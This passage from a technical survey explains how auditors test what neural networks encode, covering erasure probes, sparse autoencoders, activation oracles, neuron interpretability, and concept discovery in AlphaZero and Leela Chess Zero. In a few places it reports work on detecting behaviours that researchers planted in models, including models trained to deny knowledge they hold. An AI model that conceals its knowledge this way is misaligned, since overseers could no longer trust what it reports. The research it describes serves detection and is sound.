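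| Erasure of an optimised set of directions (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Linear replacement (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Non-linear replacement (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the opposite side of the probes' boundaries instead of removing the directions. It had the most consistent effect on BERT's verb choices, but no method was reliable at every layer. Non-linear replacement scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

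Erasure can score low on completeness even when it has removed the information. If a validation probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every erased activation, completeness would be only 0.2, even though the probe could no longer tell singular from plural. Every English subject also has grammatical number, so the validation probes never saw an activation without it in training. Canby and colleagues suspect that this mismatch between the training data and the erased activations explains much of the gap. An auditor should therefore also check whether a newly trained probe can recover the concept after erasure.

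### Checks in the order an auditor would run them

1. Before training anything, patch the whole activation at the chosen site and measure the effect on the output. If there is none, try patching it together with one other position in the same layer, because the network may need both.
2. Learn a linear direction and test it on names, subjects and sentence patterns that were not in its training data. Report interchange accuracy next to the network's own accuracy on the task.
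3. Repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a benchmark, CausalGym, in which DAS found effects even in a newly initialised model.
4. Divide the learned effect by the whole-activation effect. If the ratio is well above 1, retrain with the whole-activation effect as the target, and do not count the excess as evidence of use.
5. Look for an unusual route. In a feed-forward step, remove the part of the direction that the next weights ignore, rescale the rest and patch again. Elsewhere, hold the attention weights fixed.
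6. Compare the patched activations with natural ones that have the same concept values, and look for units that only the patch switches on. Repeat the test in several contexts.
7. For erasure or replacement, measure completeness and selectivity before interpreting the output. If completeness is low, an unchanged output says little about whether the network uses the concept. If selectivity is low, a changed output may be due to damage to something else.

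## Searching for knowledge that nobody has named

ICON's unexplained share may include concepts that nobody thought to label. Auditors look for such concepts with tools that generate candidates from the activations, either by splitting the activations into features or by describing the activations in words.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidates for unnamed concepts are the network's individual neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

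Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). When only B is present, the activation measures 1 along B's direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so a later layer that replaces negative values with zero recovers B alone. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, but all three together cancel to (0, 0). Reading the neurons one at a time would not reveal the concepts, because the first neuron responds to all three and the second to B and C.

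A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions without any labels. From an activation *h*, it computes an activity for each of its *m* features, then rebuilds the activation from them:

*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ*)

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₘdₘ* + constant.

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, and *m* is usually much larger than the number of entries in *h*. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise the average, over many activations, of

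‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *fₘ*).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active for any one input, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the most active features. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters.

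### Labelling and searching the features

A new feature is a direction identified only by a number. To label it, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. A language model usually does this, because a list can contain more than 100,000 features. MIT News described an early automatic method for labelling neurons in image networks, which gave one neuron the label "the top boundary of horizontal objects".

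A second model can then test the label by using it to predict which new inputs will activate the feature. The result depends on the inputs chosen for comparison. If a feature responds only to Colorado but is labeled "US states", the predictions will be mostly right on random text, which rarely mentions any state, but wrong on a passage about Utah.

A label based on inputs can also miss what a feature or neuron does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

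An auditor can search feature labels for a word such as "hospital", but has to think of the word first. A more open search compares two sets of inputs, such as those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and ranks the features by how much their activity differs. Other searches rank features by their effect on the output, or compare their activity before and after further training.

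Such searches produce false discoveries unless the auditor corrects for the number of features. If 100,000 features have no real connection with the errors, about 5,000 will still pass a significance test at the 0.05 level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this risk with a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing features on half of the data and testing them on the other half.

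### What SAE features have found and missed

Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have led to findings that interventions supported. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features in Gemma language models on names the models knew facts about and names they did not, and found features that marked a name as familiar or unfamiliar. Steering with an "unfamiliar" feature made a model refuse questions about things it knew, and steering with a "familiar" one made it invent facts about things it did not know. The researchers had chosen the contrast in advance but had not known that the models would represent it in this form. SAE-based tools were also the best of the earlier white-box methods at revealing planted knowledge in models that researchers had trained to infer a user's gender and deny knowing it.

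SAEs are less useful when a simpler method is available. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on the original activations across 113 classification datasets, including conditions with few examples or wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes were better than SAE probes at recognising harmful requests of kinds that were not in the training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to work on specific problems with measurable results.

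Probes need labels, so they cannot find a concept that nobody has named, and this is a fair reason to search with SAEs instead. But if a probe finds information that no small set of SAE features expresses equally well, the SAE's list of features is incomplete or has divided the concept awkwardly. A search for unknown concepts would have the same problem, and the auditor would have no labels to reveal it.

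One cause is absorption, which the activity penalty encourages. Suppose a network stores "starts with S" along one direction and the word "short" along another at right angles to it, and its activation for "short" is the sum of the two. An SAE with a feature for each direction rebuilds this activation with a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum, it rebuilds the activation by itself, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". Chanin and coworkers found such gaps in real SAEs in 2024. The auditor sees a feature with a convincing label and many correct examples, but not the exceptions. A related problem is splitting, in which a longer list replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones.

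The list of features also depends on the SAE's random starting point. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different starting points. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both lists. An auditor could therefore find a feature in one run and miss it in another, although the missing feature may still be present in a split or merged form.

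Méloux and colleagues also warn that SAEs can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In 2025, Heap and coworkers found that labels for features from random transformers were about as accurate as labels for features from trained ones. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing. The auditor therefore needs to compare the trained network's features with those of a random network, as with probes.

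Finally, an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, and the error can contain information that the network needs but that no search of the SAE's features can find. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

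### Tools that describe activations in words

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a copy of the model under study and inserted activations from the original into its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by an ordinary question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, the method changes the oracle's early activation *h* to

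*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the activation from the target model. The added vector has the direction of *v* and the length of *h*, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions that the target model had received. In the second, it answered yes/no questions about properties of a text, such as its sentiment or truth. In the third, which made up about 60% of the data, it predicted the words just before or after the place the activations came from. This task needs no labels, because any text supplies the correct answers.

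On four tests with planted behaviours, the best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods. They also answered new kinds of classification question on which untrained copies scored close to chance. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty.

An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything useful from the activation. It may recover the nearby words and infer the answer from them, which researchers call text inversion. It may also use its own knowledge, since it began as a copy of a capable model. To rule out both, Karvonen and colleagues used models they had trained on invented biographies. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had never seen the biographies. In the open models, its accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food rose from about 5% before oracle training to about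 14% after. That accuracy is low, but it is evidence that the oracle reads some information from the activation.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) applied the published oracles for Qwen3 models to new problems. The table lists four of the paper's controls, with results from an earlier post about the experiments, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

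| Control | Source of guesses it detects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the oracle without any activations | The oracle's own knowledge | On topics censored in China, it sometimes revealed more than with activations |
| Give an ordinary copy of the model the text | The text as a whole | On most of the censored topics, it did about as well as the oracle |
| Keep the words but change the earlier prompt | The words at the chosen position | The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases |
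| Keep the words but change the earlier reasoning | Words close to the chosen position | Each correct change in the answer repeated a word from just before that position |

In the third control, the target model received either a complete problem or one with information missing, then wrote the same neutral phrase in both conditions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle never identified the missing information, and when the problem was complete, it still reported that something was missing 59% of the time. These results count against the oracle only if the activations at those phrases contain information that distinguishes the two conditions. A probe that separated the conditions on held-out examples would have shown that they do.

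In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the correct answer was −8369. A language model also classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers in one set of reasoning problems as vague or generic, which makes them hard to prove wrong.

The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" vector to a model's activations, the oracle detected a change before it was visible in the text. The oracle was also better than a text-only model at predicting the preceding words, with an F1 score of 45% against 19.5%. On multiple-choice questions about why a model had changed its reasoning, it scored 66% against 47%, but there were only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers. *Building better activation oracles*, a 2026 follow-up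 that changed the training data and used more layers, reports only marginal gains in capability.

An auditor should therefore ask the oracle each question with the real activations, with no activations, and with activations from an input for which the answer should differ. The answers are evidence that the oracle is reading the activations only if they change correctly between the last two conditions while the nearby words stay the same.

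### The dispute over single neurons

SAEs and oracles are both built on the assumption that the network's own neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped develop the case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this assumption rests on a misdiagnosis.

The main evidence comes from the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while those in larger versions covered particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the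 idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated concepts, because the smallest versions should then have mixed them most.

Cammarata also reinterprets the classic neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape that both contain. In a well-known circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination. Many other mixtures arise as a neuron's response broadens during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

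For language models, the essay gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and says the exact figures depend on how much weak activity to include and on what counts as one function.

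The InceptionV1 result is good evidence that a network of that size can do the task with legible neurons, but weaker evidence about existing networks, because the retrained network is a different one. Cammarata also retrained the original design and reports that even its least legible neurons came to respond to related features.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports objections that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly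 changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that the result is not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because naming a neuron doesn't explain what the network does with it. In the toy network, an auditor who had named *a* and *b* would still have missed their product *c*. With 1,000 neurons, there are 499,500 pairs to consider.

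### Tests of the claim in language models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) gives more detailed evidence from Goodfire. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's average prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. Automatic descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, as the Colorado example shows. In a harder test, the researchers switched off neurons and used the descriptions to simulate their activity. For high activity, this undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

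Shone and Dunlap found independent support by examining neurons' outputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron having several unrelated roles at different times. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the first Goodfire result changes with size. For 23 open models, this study measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. The model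 that Goodfire tested contains a shared expert that is always on and that Goodfire left untouched. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. These results concern sparsity, so they do not test the claim that 90% of cases have one main job. They do show that explaining a single prediction of a large model neuron by neuron would be an enormous task.

An average loss can also hide the behaviour an audit is meant to find. Suppose weak activations matter for one token in 100,000, and removing them raises the loss on that token from 2 to 10. The average rises by only 0.00008, too little to notice, but that token might be the trigger for a harmful behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related objection about the choice of texts, and proposes testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, system prompts,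 attempts to bypass safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. A description that fits ordinary text may fail on these inputs.

### Coverage, and what to do with a discovery

If Cammarata is right, an audit has a fixed list to work through, and the auditor can report what share of it has been read. In Qwen3-32B, 2 to 4% of cases were unexplained, and a similar share of the roughly 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would still be about 27,000 to 53,000. The auditor would also have to search for combinations of neurons and for rare second functions, such as the rare tornado mode that Tigges and colleagues found in a neuron for Colorado.

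If superposition is the right explanation, no such fixed list is available. The features come from a particular SAE, and the auditor chose how many there are, so reading all 100,000 may still miss some of what the network has learned. The auditor can estimate coverage by checking how many concepts already known to be in the activations appear in the list, repeating the search with a second SAE, and measuring how much the network's output changes when the SAE's rebuilt activation replaces the original. Under either view, a missing feature does not show that the network lacks the knowledge.

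The dispute matters less when an auditor is looking for candidates, because they can search both neurons and SAE features and test whatever turns up. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen without training usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but better than keyword search. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training.

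A candidate becomes a hypothesis when its label implies predictions that could fail. If the label is right, the "John" neuron should be active for other famous Johns and inactive for similar people with other names. Switching it off should also make "John" less likely after both the password and the Gospel prompts, and by more than switching off other neurons that are equally active there. The auditor should write down these predictions before running the tests, and test on inputs that were not used in the search. If the neuron's activity matches the label but switching it off does not change the output, the auditor can report only that the concept is decodable.

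## Chess knowledge in AlphaZero: from known concepts to new ones

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Researchers have probed it for concepts chess players know, searched it for concepts they don't, and tried to teach the new ones to grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an expected result *y* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The search uses these outputs to explore continuations and choose a move. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and *y* closer to the actual results of games.

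### Probing for known concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero's neural network without its search. They probed each of the network's 20 main layers, where an activation has 16,384 numbers, for chess concepts at many points during a million training steps. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that computes separate scores for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A program could label any position with these concepts.

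For each concept, layer and training step, they fitted a linear probe to up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with graded values, they minimised

average of (*w*·*h* + *k* − *c*)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|),

where *h* is the activation and *c* is the concept's value. The penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which limits how much the probe can work out for itself. The score on new positions was

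*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − prediction)² / Σ(*c* − average *c*)²,

so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. As controls, they ran the same probes on the raw input, on the untrained network and with random labels.

Many concepts became much easier to decode at around 32,000 training steps. For Stockfish's overall score, *r*² exceeded 0.75 at layer 10 from 64,000 steps on. Most probes stopped improving by about layer 10, but the probe for whether the opponent threatened immediate checkmate kept improving through the later layers. Detecting this threat requires accounting for the opponent's possible replies.

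Other concepts, especially those about pawns, were harder to decode, and a few scored near zero throughout. The network may still represent them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that the penalty can hide a concept that the network stores separately for each square. For example, if the network marks a capturable queen on the queen's own square, a probe with few weights may cover only the squares where queens are most often capturable.

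Some of the probe's errors probably reflect a real difference between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Among the positions where the probe was most wrong about Stockfish's overall score, 12 had predictions that were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula does not need to anticipate the capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to anticipate it.

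### Relating concepts to the expected result

To relate the concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues predicted *y* from the concept values alone:

*y* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *k*),

where tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When they used only the differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the values that chess books give the pieces after 128,000 steps. With six broader Stockfish concepts, the weights for material (the value of the pieces) and space differed from zero by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000.

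These weights do not show that the network uses the concepts. A concept can get a large weight just by correlating with something the network does use, and nobody can list everything AlphaZero responds to in order to rule this out. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation. Testing for causation by changing the position is difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

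Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, provided behavioural evidence by examining games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought that AlphaZero improved mainly in judging material between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, and in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. His assessment broadly matches the order in which the weights grew, but it does not identify what the network computes.

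A second training run produced similar probe results, but move choices could differ sharply between runs. In one common opening, two of four networks gave about 90% probability to a knight move, while the other two gave 86 to 89% to a pawn move. An auditor should therefore not assume that a finding about one network's play applies to another with the same design and training method.

### Finding concept vectors without labels

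The known concepts explained little of what happens in AlphaZero's later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those layers for concepts that motivate a plan over several moves. They started with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because the choice of move there probably depends on something learned late in training. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, a large gap at AlphaZero's level.

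For each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several poorer alternatives. Let *h*⁺*ₜ* be the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *h*⁻*ₜ,ⱼ* the activation at the same depth in an alternative that branches off at move *j*. The method looks for the concept vector *v* that solves

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*vₙ*|, subject to *v*·*h*⁺*ₜ* ≥ *v*·*h*⁻*ₜ,ⱼ* for every *t* and *j*.

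The inequality is reversed for a concept that the chosen line avoids. Finding the vector is a convex optimisation problem, so any minimum an algorithm finds is the best possible. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so the problem also needs a condition such as a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the chosen line's activation exceeds the alternative's by (2, 1) at one step and (2, −1) at another. With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is (0.5, 0). Its second entry is zero because the difference in that position changes sign between the steps.

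Finding such a vector proves very little, because a position provides at most a few dozen inequalities while an activation has 16,384 numbers. Some vector will almost always fit, whatever the reason for AlphaZero's choice.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested the optimisation method on concepts with human labels. At layer 19, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples of concepts about pieces and 76% of those of Stockfish concepts. Steering AlphaZero with the vectors for known strategic themes also improved its moves on puzzles about those themes, especially when the vectors had done well on new examples. These results are good evidence that the method can find directions that affect the network's play, but they do not cover the newly discovered concepts.

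### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected further positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen line, and called these the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier training version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes to minimise

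Σ *p*teacher(move) · log[*p*teacher(move) / *p*student(move)],

which is zero when the two networks give every move the same probability. They then measured how often the student and teacher preferred the same move on the remaining prototypes. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps by self-play.

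Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students trained on prototypes outperformed them even on random positions, so the prototypes may be better training material in general, perhaps because they are harder. Training a student on the prototypes of a different concept would help show how much of the gain is specific to the concept.

The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers took 17,184 positions from each source, ran them through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations occupied. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied at the input (730 against 728). They then used singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions for describing the activations,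 and gave each concept vector a novelty score:

novelty = ‖*v* − best fit from *k* human directions‖² − ‖*v* − best fit from *k* AlphaZero directions‖².

For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8) and *k* be 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best fit is (0.6, 0) and the error is 0.8² = 0.64. If the AlphaZero direction is (0, 1), the error is 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates.

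A positive score means that the vector fits activations from AlphaZero's games better than activations from grandmasters' games. People may still know the idea, because players may understand plans that rarely arise in their games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which could favor AlphaZero in the comparison.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters took part in the human study: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

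| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before instruction and 47% afterwards.

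One concept involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, this weakness let White sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before instruction and two of four afterwards. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles had in common, so any learning came from examples rather than an explanation.

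The sample is too small to measure the size of the effect. If each player were equally likely to gain or lose, all four would improve one time in 16. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. At 0.32, the gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, but that calculation treats the 13 score changes as independent, although they came from only four players.

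The study also had no comparison group, so the players may have improved because they got used to the puzzles or learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. A better design would teach half the players one concept and half another, then test everyone on both. If players improved more on the concept they had studied, that would be evidence that they had learned the concept and not just AlphaZero's style.

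### What successful teaching can show

Even a large gain in a controlled study would not prove that AlphaZero uses the concept vector. The vector only selects the puzzles. Students learn from AlphaZero's moves, which are strong whether or not the vector influenced them. Suppose that *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.6 in the toy network that outputs 2*a*. If we select examples where *b* is +1, *a* is +1 in 80% of them. A student could learn from these examples that the output is usually 2, even though the network ignores *b*.

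Teachability is therefore evidence that a set of examples contains information a learner can apply to new cases. To test whether the network uses the new concept, an auditor would erase or reverse the concept's vector on positions not used to find it, and check whether the network's preference moved from AlphaZero's plan to the human one. In one of the study's positions, most players would continue attacking the king with a rook capture, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. If changing the vector made the network prefer the capture, and changing other vectors of the same size did not, that would be good evidence that the network uses the concept.

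Learning from a scientific model in the same way would require a different kind of check. In chess, a deeper search can help confirm that an unfamiliar move is good, but a biologist who learned a pattern from a model of gene activity would need an experiment to find out whether the pattern was true. Showing that a student can learn to reproduce the model's answers would not be enough, because the student might only have learned the model's mistakes.

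### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have tested more directly whether a network uses the information it encodes in work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's approach. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the engine's network considers future moves even without search. The version they studied is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

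For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the network's answer but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55. A probe could also identify the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

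Because patching and probing agree, this is stronger evidence of use than the AlphaZero studies provide. The evidence covers only difficult puzzles that the network solved, and does not establish the exact algorithm. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this depends strongly on the position.

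Look-ahead can also find the right move without determining the network's final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read the top-ranked move from each layer by skipping the contributions of later layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the top-ranked move was correct at an intermediate layer but wrong in the final output. Patching and probing on these puzzles gave patterns similar to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and the final output was usually a quiet move instead.

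The researchers suspected that the late layers favoured safe play. To test this, they steered the network at layer 13 to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of these lost solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the result for random directions. But the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before. Steering may therefore have made the network more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles built around sacrifices. The recovered solutions are thus only partial evidence that a preference for safety had overridden them.

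## Knowledge a language model has but does not state

The chess network found the solution, a sacrifice, in its middle layers but then output a quiet move. Language models can likewise store facts that they do not state. Ordinary training can leave a model unable to produce a fact it has stored, and further training can teach a model to withhold one. Researchers have studied the first case by comparing ways of scoring a model's answers, and the second by planting secrets in models and measuring which tools recover them.

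### Scoring answers from inside and outside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They start with a list of candidate answers to a question and a function that scores each one. The model's knowledge, according to that function, is

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

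The function is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external one.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the reference answer if it was missing. Their internal function was a linear probe applied to the activation for a question and answer together. The table shows how the functions ranked six answers to the question of which company produced the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct and the other four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

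| Score | Top answer | Correct pairs | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of judging the answer correct when asked | Volvo Buses and BMW Group (tied) | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The best external score here is 0.625, so the relative gap is 0.375/0.625, or 60%. The probe also had the highest average *K* in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model.

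In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the correct answer appeared in none of the 1,000 samples. These missing answers limit the practical value of the hidden knowledge. Selecting the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

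### What the trained scorer contributes

The probe cannot have learned the tested facts from its own training, because the researchers kept them out of its 2,000 training questions and a linear classifier has only a few thousand weights. But it may have learned the typical form of a correct answer. Each positive training example was the model's default answer and matched the reference exactly. Each negative example was a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. The probe could separate many of these pairs by scoring tidy, standard names higher. The reference answers that the researchers added to the candidates have the same form, which may partly explain why the probe ranked them so highly.

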